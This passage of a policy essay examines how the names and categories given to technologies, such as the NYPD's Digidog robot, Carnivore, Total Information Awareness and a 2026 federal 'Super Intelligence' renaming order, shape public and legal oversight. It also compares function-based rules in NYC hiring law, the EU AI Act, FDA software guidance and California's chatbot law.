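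The police call the robot Digidog, and its maker, Boston Dynamics, calls it Spot. It has four legs, weighs about 70 pounds and can climb stairs while an operator steers it with a tablet. In April 2021 the police published a policy on "situational awareness cameras", which let officers look inside a dangerous place before they enter. The policy mentioned Digidog as an example. That same month, the city gave up its first robot, which it had leased, after the mayor's office decided it was "creepy" and "alienating".

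In 2023 the police bought two newer, more capable robots, each with a thermal camera and an arm that can open doors and lift about 24 pounds. They also bought a laser scanner that builds a three-dimensional model of the surroundings, and a sensor that detects dangerous gases. They published no addendum for any of this equipment because they considered Digidog already covered.

By then the inspector general for the police, who belongs to New York City's Department of Investigation (DOI) and audits the police under the act, had objected to this kind of filing. *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022) found that the police had largely complied with the duty to publish policies, but had grouped related technologies under single policies, which limited what the public could learn about each one and hindered audits. The inspector general read the act as requiring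 a policy for every technology. The police replied that they had grouped technologies partly because many of them work in the same way and partly because time was short. They later rejected 14 of the report's 15 recommendations.

Two years later, in the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), the inspector general this time specified when grouping technologies under one policy is acceptable. The technologies must be substantially similar in capability and use, and the policy must name each of them. Digidog did not meet these conditions. The inspector general considered it "a robot that includes situational awareness cameras" and concluded that it should have had its own policy from 2021, or that the police should at least have published an addendum for the arm and the other new equipment.

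The choice of category affected what New Yorkers could find out. The camera policy stated that there were no known health and safety issues. That is plausible for a camera, but Boston Dynamics' guide to the robot warns of broken bones and amputated fingers, tells people to stay at least two metres away, and advises against using it in homes. The police acknowledged using one in a residential setting in July 2023. The camera policy also did not explain whether the police keep laser scans or gas readings.

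The public policy left out some information that would have reassured people, such as an internal police guide's ban on using the robot as a weapon or attaching weapons to it. The same guide forbids using the robot for surveillance, even though the police had filed it under surveillance cameras.

### The four technologies that belonged where they were

The inspector general did not find that the police were simply avoiding review. The police introduced four other technologies in 2023 and covered them with addenda. In June 2023 the Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers, complained that the newly announced technologies needed new policies and public comment, but the inspector general disagreed about these four.

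| Technology | What it does | Where the police filed it | What the policy still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knightscope K5 | A security robot with cameras and heat sensors | Situational awareness cameras | Health and safety information |
| StarChase | Attaches a GPS tracker to a moving vehicle | GPS tracking devices | Its special rules, safety information and the types of data shared with outsiders |
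| IDEMIA app | Collects and compares fingerprints on a smartphone | Fingerprint scanners and portable electronic devices | Rules on keeping and accessing data |
| Augmented reality app | Shows police data about a place when an officer points a phone at it | Portable electronic devices | Rules on keeping and accessing data |

The inspector general reasoned that a new device does not need a new policy if an existing one adequately covers everything it can do. A fingerprint scanner in a phone, for example, does not need a separate policy from other fingerprint scanners. This is a sensible limit on the complaint, since requiring 90 days' notice for every new camera model would overburden both the public and the police. The distinction is harder to make for K5, which, like Digidog, is a robot with cameras. Digidog was presumably treated differently because it can open doors and move objects, which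 lets it record things it could not otherwise reach.

All four technologies were filed under the right category, but the last column of the table shows that all four policies were still incomplete. Putting a system in the correct category subjects it to the right procedure but does not ensure that anyone describes it properly.

On 4 February 2026, the NYPD "de-grouped" three policies on remote-controlled robots from situational awareness cameras, according to its own list of policies. They cover submersible robots, tactical robots and "throwbots", small robots that officers can throw into a building. The tactical policy seems most likely to cover Digidog, but the list does not name it. The police also created a separate policy for GPS trackers fired as projectiles, although the inspector general had accepted an addendum for one such tracker, StarChase. The department now lists 41 policies,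 up from 36 in 2024.

The inspector general's criticism may have contributed to the separation, but the city council had also tightened the act in 2025, and the police can't reject a law the way they rejected recommendations. It isn't clear that the separation gave the public a say. The list shows a comment period that closed in January 2026 for a new technology called Transaction Intercept, but for the three robot policies it shows only a note that the police had split them off. The public could comment on the camera policy in early 2021, before anybody knew about the arm or the laser scanner, and the list shows no later opportunity.

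Digidog is therefore good evidence that a system's category can change how much review it receives, but weaker evidence that its name can. The police had used the name "Digidog" in public all along, and it appeared in the camera policy. The heading it was listed under, and the standard text that came with that heading, hid the robot's abilities. Similarly, if the hospital's résumé screener were added to a policy on "office software", a sentence written years earlier for calendars, such as "this software makes no decisions about individuals", could be applied to the screener.

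### How cities sort what they buy

Most purchases never reach an inspector general. An official sorts them in a few minutes, and outsiders rarely see the result. Seattle, unusually, publishes these decisions in quarterly reports. Under the city's surveillance ordinance, its technology department decides whether a product that another department wants counts as surveillance technology. The department that wants the product must write an impact report, hold public meetings and get the council's approval only if it does.

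Seattle's test is roughly whether a technology observes or analyses identifiable people in a way that is likely to raise concerns about matters such as civil liberties or racial equity. The vendor's name for the product is not formally a factor. The test works well for a street-corner camera but less well for Microsoft Copilot Studio, which is used to build AI agents and appears in one of the quarterly reports. One department might build an agent that answers questions about parking permits, while another might build one that searches residents' complaints for people who often criticise the city. An official who reviews Copilot Studio before either agent exists has to judge a function the product does not yet have. To catch the second agent, the city would need to review what its staff build as well as what they buy.

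San Diego's experience shows why officials want to keep routine products out of such reviews. Its 2022 surveillance ordinance required technologies to go through a volunteer privacy board and then the city council. The ordinance defined surveillance technology broadly, and city staff complained that it covered ordinary equipment and delayed its use. In 2024 the council added exemptions over the objections of privacy advocates.

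Exempting simple products such as door-card readers gives a review board more time for facial recognition, but departments will then want their own products to qualify for the exemption. An exemption can reduce the number of reviews without anyone renaming a system, much as federal agencies lost some "high-impact" designations when the White House narrowed the test. Seattle's practice of publishing what officials decided to leave out is probably the best safeguard, because it lets outsiders challenge doubtful exemptions.

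### Where "tool" brings disclosure

A New York City agency that describes a system as an "algorithmic tool" takes on a duty to disclose it. A local law of 2022 requires city agencies to report every year on their algorithmic tools, including each tool's purpose, the data it uses and any vendor involved, and the city then publishes the results. The label therefore singles a system out, even though supporters and critics of the word "tool" mostly agree that it makes a system sound ordinary.

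Under the city's three criteria, the software must support an agency's decisions, have a material effect on the public, and rely on a complex method of data analysis, such as machine learning. Spreadsheets, spell checkers and software for ordering office supplies do not count.

Suppose a city agency installed the résumé screener. It would meet the first criterion because its model learned from past applications, and the second because its scores lead to rejections. The third is easier to dispute. Rejected applicants are members of the public who lose the chance of a job, but an agency that did not want to report the screener might describe hiring as internal management, which the law excludes. Neither argument depends on whether the vendor calls the screener a tool, an assistant or an agent. An agency that claimed the law on tools does not cover AI agents would be making a poor legal argument,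 though a busy official filling in the form could make the same mistake innocently.

The word "tool" has its effect in New York because of how the city defines it. The city could have written "algorithmic agent" or "algorithmic system" with the same three criteria and received the same reports. This makes it hard to recommend one label for every purpose, since a word that reassures buyers in a sales brochure may create obligations for them when it appears in a statute.

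All these procedures depend on somebody filling in a form. Nari Johnson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that cities often acquire AI outside the usual purchasing process. A department can buy a cheap product without competitive bids, accept a free one or get one through a university partnership. A vendor can also add AI features to software the city bought years ago.

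These routes weaken the influence of labels in one way, because no reviewer sees the product under any name. But an unchanged name could still hide a new function. If a vendor's automatic software update adds automated screening to a personnel system that keeps its old name, the hospital may never ask whether it has acquired something new. New York's police, by contrast, had to decide whether their robots were an enhancement.

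The study is small, and people who agree to an interview about buying AI probably pay more attention to it than most of their colleagues. It can therefore show how systems miss review, but not how often they do. It still suggests that purchase price is an important trigger for review. A city that reviews only large contracts would examine an expensive agent that books meeting rooms but not a free one that rejects job applicants, even though the free one can do more harm.

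### Britain's homicide prediction project

In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a project that Britain's Ministry of Justice had first called the "homicide prediction project" and later renamed "sharing data to improve risk assessment". The ministry was working with police forces, including Greater Manchester's, to explore whether data about offenders could better identify people at risk of committing murder.

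Both names are accurate, as the three descriptions of the résumé screener were, but they draw attention to different things. The first states what the researchers wanted to predict, which raises the obvious questions of how often the prediction would be wrong and what would happen to the people it picked out. The second describes an administrative activity that nobody could oppose in principle. A journalist looking through a list of government projects would be much more likely to stop at the first.

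It is unclear whether anything besides the name changed. The ministry told the press that the project was for research only and used data about people with at least one conviction. Statewatch disputed this, pointing to a data-sharing agreement that also seemed to cover victims and people who had sought help from the police. The documents also listed sensitive information about mental health, addiction and self-harm. British data protection law requires an organisation to assess in advance any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk for people, whatever the project is called.

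Scrutiny of the project did not fall in the end. Statewatch obtained the documents through freedom of information requests, and newspaper headlines used the old name or an even blunter version about predicting murder. The story was more interesting because officials had tried to leave an unwelcome name behind. It is harder to tell whether the milder name delayed that attention. The project began in 2023, more than two years before the public heard of it, but many government research projects receive no attention whatever they are called.

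The word "research" probably affected oversight more than the change of title did. If a system informs no decisions, there is no applicant or prisoner to notify and nothing to appeal. That is reasonable while it remains true, but the risk is that officials later start using the results without changing the description. A hospital that tested its screener on old applications would be doing research, but it would need to recognize that this had changed once it sent the first letter to a real applicant.

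### From Carnivore to DCS1000

American officials had faced a similar embarrassment in 2000, when the public learned that the FBI had an internet wiretapping system called Carnivore. The bureau installed a computer at an internet provider, and its software searched passing traffic for the communications that a court order covered. Critics worried that it could also collect other people's communications. FBI staff had chosen the name because the software got at the "meat" of an investigation. The name made a technical problem easy to explain and made the bureau look predatory. Congress held hearings, and the Justice Department commissioned an outside review.

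By early 2001 the FBI was calling the system DCS1000, short for Digital Collection System, a name that conveyed almost nothing. The software was still under development, but its purpose had not changed and the FBI still needed a court order to use it. This case should therefore show whether a dull name is enough to end scrutiny.

Public interest faded after the name change, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed the whole debate over surveillance a few months later, so the decline can't be attributed to the new name. In October 2001 Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's power to collect information about internet traffic. The act also required an agency that installs its own device on a public provider's network to record who installed it, how they configured it and what it collected, and to give that record to the court. Because this duty applies whenever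 an agency installs such a device, the provision did not need to mention "Carnivore" or "DCS1000".

A 2002 law required the Justice Department to tell Congress how often it had used "DCS 1000", including under its old name or in any later version. The drafters had allowed for another renaming, but they did not anticipate that the FBI would stop using its own software. The bureau reported that it had not used the program in fiscal years 2002 and 2003, and had instead carried out 13 internet wiretaps with commercial products.

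Congress learned of the wiretaps that used commercial products because the FBI included them in its reports. On a narrow reading, the reporting law covered only versions of DCS1000, the new name for Carnivore, so the bureau could have reported zero. The Patriot Act's duty would have covered any device the agency installed, including a commercial one. Renaming Carnivore therefore did little to weaken formal oversight, but switching to a commercial supplier could have left the FBI with nothing to report under the law that named the system.

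### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave an even less fortunate name, Total Information Awareness, to a programme to develop software that could search large collections of travel, financial and other records for signs of terrorist planning. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser whose convictions over the Iran-Contra affair an appeals court had overturned, ran it. His office's emblem showed an eye on top of a pyramid looking out over the globe. In February 2003 Congress threatened to cut off funding unless the Pentagon explained the programme within 90 days, and it restricted the system's use on Americans.

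DARPA delivered its explanation in May and, in the same document, renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. It said the old name had given some people the impression that the system would compile dossiers on American citizens. The initials and most of the research stayed the same. DARPA also described how it meant to protect privacy, but the Pentagon's inspector general found later that year that the agency had not formally assessed the effects on privacy.

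The renaming did not protect the programme from Congress. The February restrictions also covered successor programmes, and in September 2003 Congress ended the programme's funding under its new name. Legislators had argued about the programme for months, so changing one word did not make them lose track of it. A tactful name might have helped an unknown project more, as it perhaps helped the British one for two years.

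Parts of the research survived. The same law allowed continued funding for some counterterrorism tools through a classified section of the budget. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two components had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency. The one meant to connect the programme's tools had been renamed Basketball, and the other had been renamed Topsail.

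Public scrutiny of these components clearly fell, probably more because they became secret than because they were renamed. They had also moved to another agency, and once they were secret, the public could not have examined them even under the name Total Information Awareness. Some members of Congress could still review the classified budget. The new names may have helped hide the components' connection to the original program from people without clearance.

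Scholars in science studies would call the episode boundary-work, since the Pentagon was trying to separate legitimate research on terrorists from domestic spying. That description fits, but it doesn't show how much the wording affected the outcome. A better comparison would be a case where many systems were renamed at once but kept the same budgets, owners and legal status. The federal government did almost exactly that in 2026.

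### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

President Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) on 29 September. The order directs the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a page that tracks the order, quotes a clause under which officials "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in such settings. Agencies have no deadline for the change.

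*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order justifies the new term by stating that current systems do far more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and that the term better captures their promise. Yet the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever already counts as artificial intelligence under the function-based definition that Congress adopted in 2021. The term therefore legally covers both a system that recommends which nurses to interview and the most capable model in the world.

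Existing duties therefore remain the same. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the order does not alter statutes, regulations, contracts or documents that agencies have already issued. For example, a veterans' hospital that uses the résumé screener must still follow the White House memo on high-impact AI. The president changed the name but not the categories, whereas New York's police reduced review of the robot dog through their choice of category, without renaming it.

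Agencies have been uneven in replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (SI). Inside the Suits recorded that on 2 October the government's website AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI". The White House changed its menu from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI" but left one link to "AI.Gov". In December Giella found that the State Department described an economic security initiative as its main effort on Super Intelligence but used "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the twelve projects it listed under one of its offices had "AI" in their names.

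None of this necessarily violates the order, which sets no date and does not require anyone to rewrite old documents. But it does make the government's work harder to check. The White House's fact sheet referred to the previous administration's "SI policies" but left the title of "America's AI Action Plan" unchanged. Searching federal records for only "AI" or only "SI" will now miss some documents. Comparing federal AI inventories from different years, as Brookings did, also gets harder if an agency changes the words in an entry.

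Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 30 September that keeps California's state agencies using "artificial intelligence", whatever term the federal government prefers. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) described the order as "declaring the obvious". State laws and agency documents will therefore keep using the same term, but the order imposes no new checks on any system.

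Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that companies may now see "SI" in federal material while state laws and their own contracts, internal policies and vendor questionnaires still say "AI". The two terms may refer to the same systems in one document but not in another. Wiley's alert adds that federal language could also diverge from international standards.

A hospital whose policy requires staff to register all AI could easily make a mistake when a federal form asks whether it uses any "Super Intelligence" (SI). A purchasing officer who takes that term to mean machines smarter than people might sincerely answer no and leave out the hospital's résumé screener. The hospital could prevent this by adding one sentence to its policy, stating that "SI" in a federal document means AI as federal law defines it unless the document says otherwise. Replacing "AI" with "SI" throughout its policies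 would be riskier, because the wording would no longer match the state laws and contracts that the policies are meant to implement.

The officer's misunderstanding would be natural, because AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. The opposite confusion is also possible. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, Giella reports. Under the federal government's current vocabulary, a ban on "Super Intelligence" would include software that ranks nurses, which Sanders presumably did not mean. Legislators who want special duties for the most powerful systems will have to define those systems by capability, since the government now uses "Super Intelligence" for nearly all AI.

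The order has not transferred existing reviews, but new institutions have adopted its terms. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence and three other officials. A body with that name could eventually claim authority over systems that other offices now review. Such a claim would result from the powers the president or Congress gives it, though the shared name may make the claim sound natural.

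Changing the legal definition of AI would matter more. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to the existing definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, but on 6 December Giella still described the borrowed definition as the one in force for the order. If Congress replaced the current definition with one that covered only the most advanced models, duties that rely on it would no longer cover the résumé screener, even if no agency reclassified anything. A new definition with the same scope would leave those duties unchanged.

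Such a change seems unlikely soon. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that the next Congress would keep the term "artificial intelligence" and use "SI" only for models at or near superintelligence. Until Congress acts, a federal reviewer who receives the screener under its new description must answer the same legal questions as before, as long as whoever filled in the form recognised it as AI.

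## Whether rules based on function can be escaped by describing a system differently

A federal official who classifies the résumé screener by what it does can ignore whether the form calls it AI or Super Intelligence. But someone still has to state what it does, and most functional rules leave room for argument. A vendor that gains nothing by renaming its product can instead claim a smaller role for it, saying that it merely "assists" a recruiter, "prepares" a file or "supports" a doctor.

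How easily a company can escape a function-based rule by describing its system differently depends on the wording of the law and on who applies it. Often the company that sells or uses a system is the first to judge whether the law covers it. This is true of New York City's law on hiring software, the European Union's law on high-risk AI, the American exemption for some medical software, and California's law on companion chatbots.

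### New York City and "substantially assist"

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers "automated employment decision tools", since July 2023. The definition quoted in Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* covers software that derives from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and issues a "simplified output" such as a score or a recommendation. The software qualifies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion.

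An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, the share of a group that the software selects divided by the share it selects from the most selected group. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which the software advances 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent), so the impact ratio for women is about 0.98. The software also advances 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, which gives Native American women an impact ratio of 0.79.

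The law sets no minimum ratio, but American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, so a published audit could help a rejected applicant sue. Employers therefore have a reason beyond the auditor's fee to avoid being covered by the law.

On an ordinary reading, software "substantially assists" a recruiter whenever it makes a real difference to the recruiter's choice. The department's rule recognises only three situations:

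- The employer relies solely on the output and considers nothing else.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

If a hospital gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent, and experience and an interview 30 percent each, the law applies. If it changes the weights to a third each, the score no longer outweighs any other criterion and the law probably doesn't apply, even though the software is identical and its score may still decide who gets the job. Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that the definition appears to let employers skip the audit when their use falls outside the situations it lists.

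The department narrowed some parts of the rule, but between the second draft and the final version it widened the definition of machine learning and related techniques. It also included an example in which an employer needs an audit for software that screens résumés early on, even though people make the final hiring decision. An employer in New York therefore cannot avoid an audit just because a human makes the final decision, though it may be able to if the software's score was only one factor among several.

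### What outsiders can find out

Employers decide for themselves which situation they are in. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined how much the public can see of these decisions. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might.

| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice to applicants |
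|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one employer's behaviour.

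The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used any such software, some may have given its scores little weight, and others may have e-mailed their notices to applicants. The term "null compliance" in the study's title means that an outsider who finds no audit report cannot tell whether the employer has violated the law or falls outside it. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, restaurants or hospitals.

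Some employers seem to have misunderstood the rule, or to have hoped that applicants would misunderstand it. One published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its software was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. Not relying solely on such tools does not exempt an employer, because the law also covers employers that give a score the most weight or let it overrule a recruiter.

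The published audits probably make the products look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the researchers collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many products on the market fall below that level, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, and found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

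### The comptroller's audit

The city could check employers' judgements, but it has rarely done so. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 percent of them never reached the department.

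Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department acknowledged its limited technical expertise but did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help in deciding whether a product counted as a covered tool. The department also received very few complaints, which is unsurprising because applicants are unlikely to complain about software if nobody has told them that it scored them.

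The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software where appropriate. A demonstration would show an inspector what the software produces but not how much weight recruiters give to a score, which an inspector could learn only from the hiring records. The rule seems unchanged, as the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page still listed the 2023 version in July 2026.

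Connecticut has chosen a broader trigger. From October 2027, its law will cover software whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. A score that counts for a third could well be a substantial factor, so the hospital with three equal criteria would probably have to comply. But Connecticut does not require a bias audit. Employers will mainly have to notify applicants, and the notice must include the product's trade name. An applicant may therefore learn that a product called Recruiting Agent assessed the application, what data it used and for what purpose.

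### The EU's exemption for minor tasks

New York's test depends on how each employer uses a score, while the EU AI Act's depends mainly on the use that the provider, usually the vendor, intends for the product. Annex III of the act lists uses that are normally high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include analysing and filtering job applications, including CV screening. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk management.

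Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. A system has to meet at least one of four conditions:

| Condition | A hiring product that might meet it |
|---|---|
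| It performs a narrow procedural task | Software that copies dates and qualifications from résumés into a table |
| It improves the result of something a person has already done | Software that corrects the grammar of a letter a recruiter wrote |
| It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review | Software that alerts a manager when a recruiter has become unusually strict |
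| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Software that translates foreign certificates before a recruiter reads them |

A vendor could describe almost any screening product as preparatory, since a person usually makes the final choice. The act limits this by always treating a system on the list as high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling, a term the act takes from EU data protection law, means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. Software that scores nurses on their suitability for a job profiles them, so the vendor cannot rely on the word "preparatory" unless it removes the scoring.

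The vendor makes the initial assessment, and national authorities supervise it. A vendor that claims the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system, hand them over if an authority asks, and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed ending this registration duty as part of its plan to simplify the act. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected that the change would undermine accountability and public trust. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms that the duty remains. Vendors will, however, have to provide less information.

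Registration addresses part of the problem that the Cornell students ran into in New York, where an employer that decides the law does not apply leaves no public record of that decision. In the EU, a vendor that claims the exemption must register its claim, so an authority or a journalist can question it. But a vendor registers nothing if it denies that its product belongs on the high-risk list at all.

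The amending law of July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These were due to apply to hiring software from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The résumé screener's classification therefore affects vendors' plans today, but it doesn't yet bring the full set of duties.

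### Sales material as evidence

In the EU, the way a vendor promotes a product can decide whether it is high-risk, but the product's name does not. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider says in its instructions, technical documents, sales material and other statements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, apply this definition to general assistants. If a vendor promotes one for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the Commission will treat those as part of its purpose. Forbidding the screening of job applicants in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or advertisements encourage it.

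This blocks the tactic that Amazon accuses Perplexity of using with the word "agentic". A vendor that advertises automatic hiring decisions to customers creates evidence against its own claim to an exemption. However, the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

The Commission also expects to look past the division of a product into parts. The law firm Freshfields explains that the guidelines extend to agentic systems that coordinate several connected actions. A vendor can keep a component outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A vendor could not exempt the résumé screener by selling its letter-writer, timer and scoring model as three separate tools.

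A customer can also change which duties apply by changing how a system is used. If a hospital takes a general assistant that is not high-risk and adapts it to score applicants, the hospital may take on the provider's duties, even if it bought the system only as an office assistant.

AI inside a regulated product such as machinery is high-risk if it serves as a safety component and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The July amendments introduced an exemption for software used only for "user assistance", convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety, which no longer counts as a safety component. But the next paragraph of the act restores that status if a failure of the software would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer that called an automatic braking system a "driver assistant" would gain nothing from this exemption.

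### Software that supports a doctor

American law uses the language of support more directly. In 2016, Congress excluded some "clinical decision support" software from the definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require clearance or approval before a company sells them. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet all four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains with many examples.

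| Criterion | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns from devices | Works from a radiologist's written report | Measures a lump in the scan itself |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses a single blood glucose result | Tracks readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Lists treatment options for a doctor in order of priority | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
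| It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently | Lists cancer drugs together with the studies behind the ranking | Ranks depression treatments without showing which studies fit the patient |

All four criteria depend on what the maker intends the software to do. A company that is confident its product meets them can sell it without asking the FDA first. But the agency can disagree and enforce the law, and the health secretary can bring exempt software back under regulation after finding that it would probably cause serious harm.

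According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026, three weeks after a version that had replaced the 2022 guidance. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concluded that the January changes were not a fundamental deregulatory shift. But one provision affects how companies might describe their products. Software that gives a doctor a single answer instead of a list of options fails the third criterion, because the FDA regards a single answer as a directive. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

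A company might try to avoid regulation by presenting every answer as the only appropriate one, but the FDA's examples show the limits of this approach. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood tests. If the software predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, the FDA does intend to regulate it as a device. Likewise, software may suggest a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings without being regulated this way, but not if it also analyses the scan. Calling these products "assistants" or adding that a doctor should confirm the result would not change whether the FDA intends to regulate them.

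Urgency matters because of automation bias, which the FDA defines as people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A doctor with a few minutes to treat a possible stroke is unlikely to have time to examine the software's reasoning. The FDA therefore treats an alarm for stroke or sepsis as a device, even though the doctor can ignore it. This approach reflects human control more realistically than the screener's five-day delay does.

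Under the fourth criterion, whether software counts as a device also depends partly on what doctors are told about it. In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a patient's records and suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its vendor discloses the software's purpose, its intended users and that it learned from 100,000 cases. The software is still a device because the doctor cannot see which information it used, how representative the cases were or what influenced the suggestion. With a fuller explanation, the same software might be exempt.

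In this case a company can partly avoid regulation by how it describes its software, but the description has to be informative. That is better for patients than an exemption for using the word "support". Its weakness is that it assumes doctors will use the information. Most managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues missed more than half of the errors they were looking for. A busy doctor may not review the studies behind a recommendation even when able to, and the FDA's test covers only whether the software makes that review possible.

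### Companions, assistants and customer service

California's SB 243 comes closest to regulating a label, because it applies to "companion chatbots". According to the law firm ZwillGen, the state enacted it on 13 October 2025, after lawsuits alleged that chatbots had contributed to suicides and fostered dependency. Among other things, operators must have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

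California's definition of a companion chatbot depends on what the system can do, not on whether anyone calls it a companion. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* quotes the definition, which requires a system to have a natural language interface, give "adaptive, human-like responses" and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Because the system only has to be "capable" of this, a company can intend its chatbot for homework and still operate a companion chatbot if the software can also befriend a teenager.

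Exclusions narrow this broad definition. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* lists three:

- Bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, technical assistance, internal research, or productivity and analysis related to source information.
- Bots in video games that can discuss only the game, and cannot talk about subjects such as mental health or self-harm.
- Stand-alone speakers that act as a "voice-activated virtual assistant", if they do not sustain a relationship or produce answers likely to provoke an emotional response.

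An earlier version of the bill excluded only customer-service bots, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators later added more exclusions, which reduced the bill's coverage without changing the word "companion".

The law does not cover a shop's chatbot that the shop uses only to handle returns. It probably does cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which answers in a human-like way, can discuss loneliness as well as spreadsheets, and may remember earlier conversations. The exclusion requires that the bot be used "only" for the listed purposes, so showing that most people use ChatGPT for work would probably not be enough. The same model might be excluded if a company installed it in a program that only summarises the company's own documents.

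The exclusion for speakers uses the word "assistant", but calling a product an assistant isn't enough to qualify it. An assistant on a phone doesn't qualify because it is not a stand-alone speaker. A speaker that sets timers and plays music would normally be excluded, but it could lose the exclusion if a software update let it remember a user's troubles and ask about them the next day, even if the hardware and name stayed the same.

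Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much purpose matters. Bass, Berry & Sims write that the purpose of a chatbot outside the exclusions does not determine whether the law applies. Crowell & Moring warn that the definition might therefore cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with fairly harmless purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* gives the example of a bot that deals with the same customer repeatedly, which someone might regard as sustaining a relationship.

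The operator has to settle such questions first, and a court may have to settle them later, because the law lets people harmed by a violation sue. This gives outsiders more power than New York's hiring law does, since that law gives applicants no such right. Users can also see how a chatbot behaves, whereas applicants cannot see how a recruiter weighed a score.

### The résumé screener in New York and Dublin

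Suppose a hospital in New York City and one in Dublin install the same résumé screener, and both keep its minimum score and its five-day delay before rejection letters go out.

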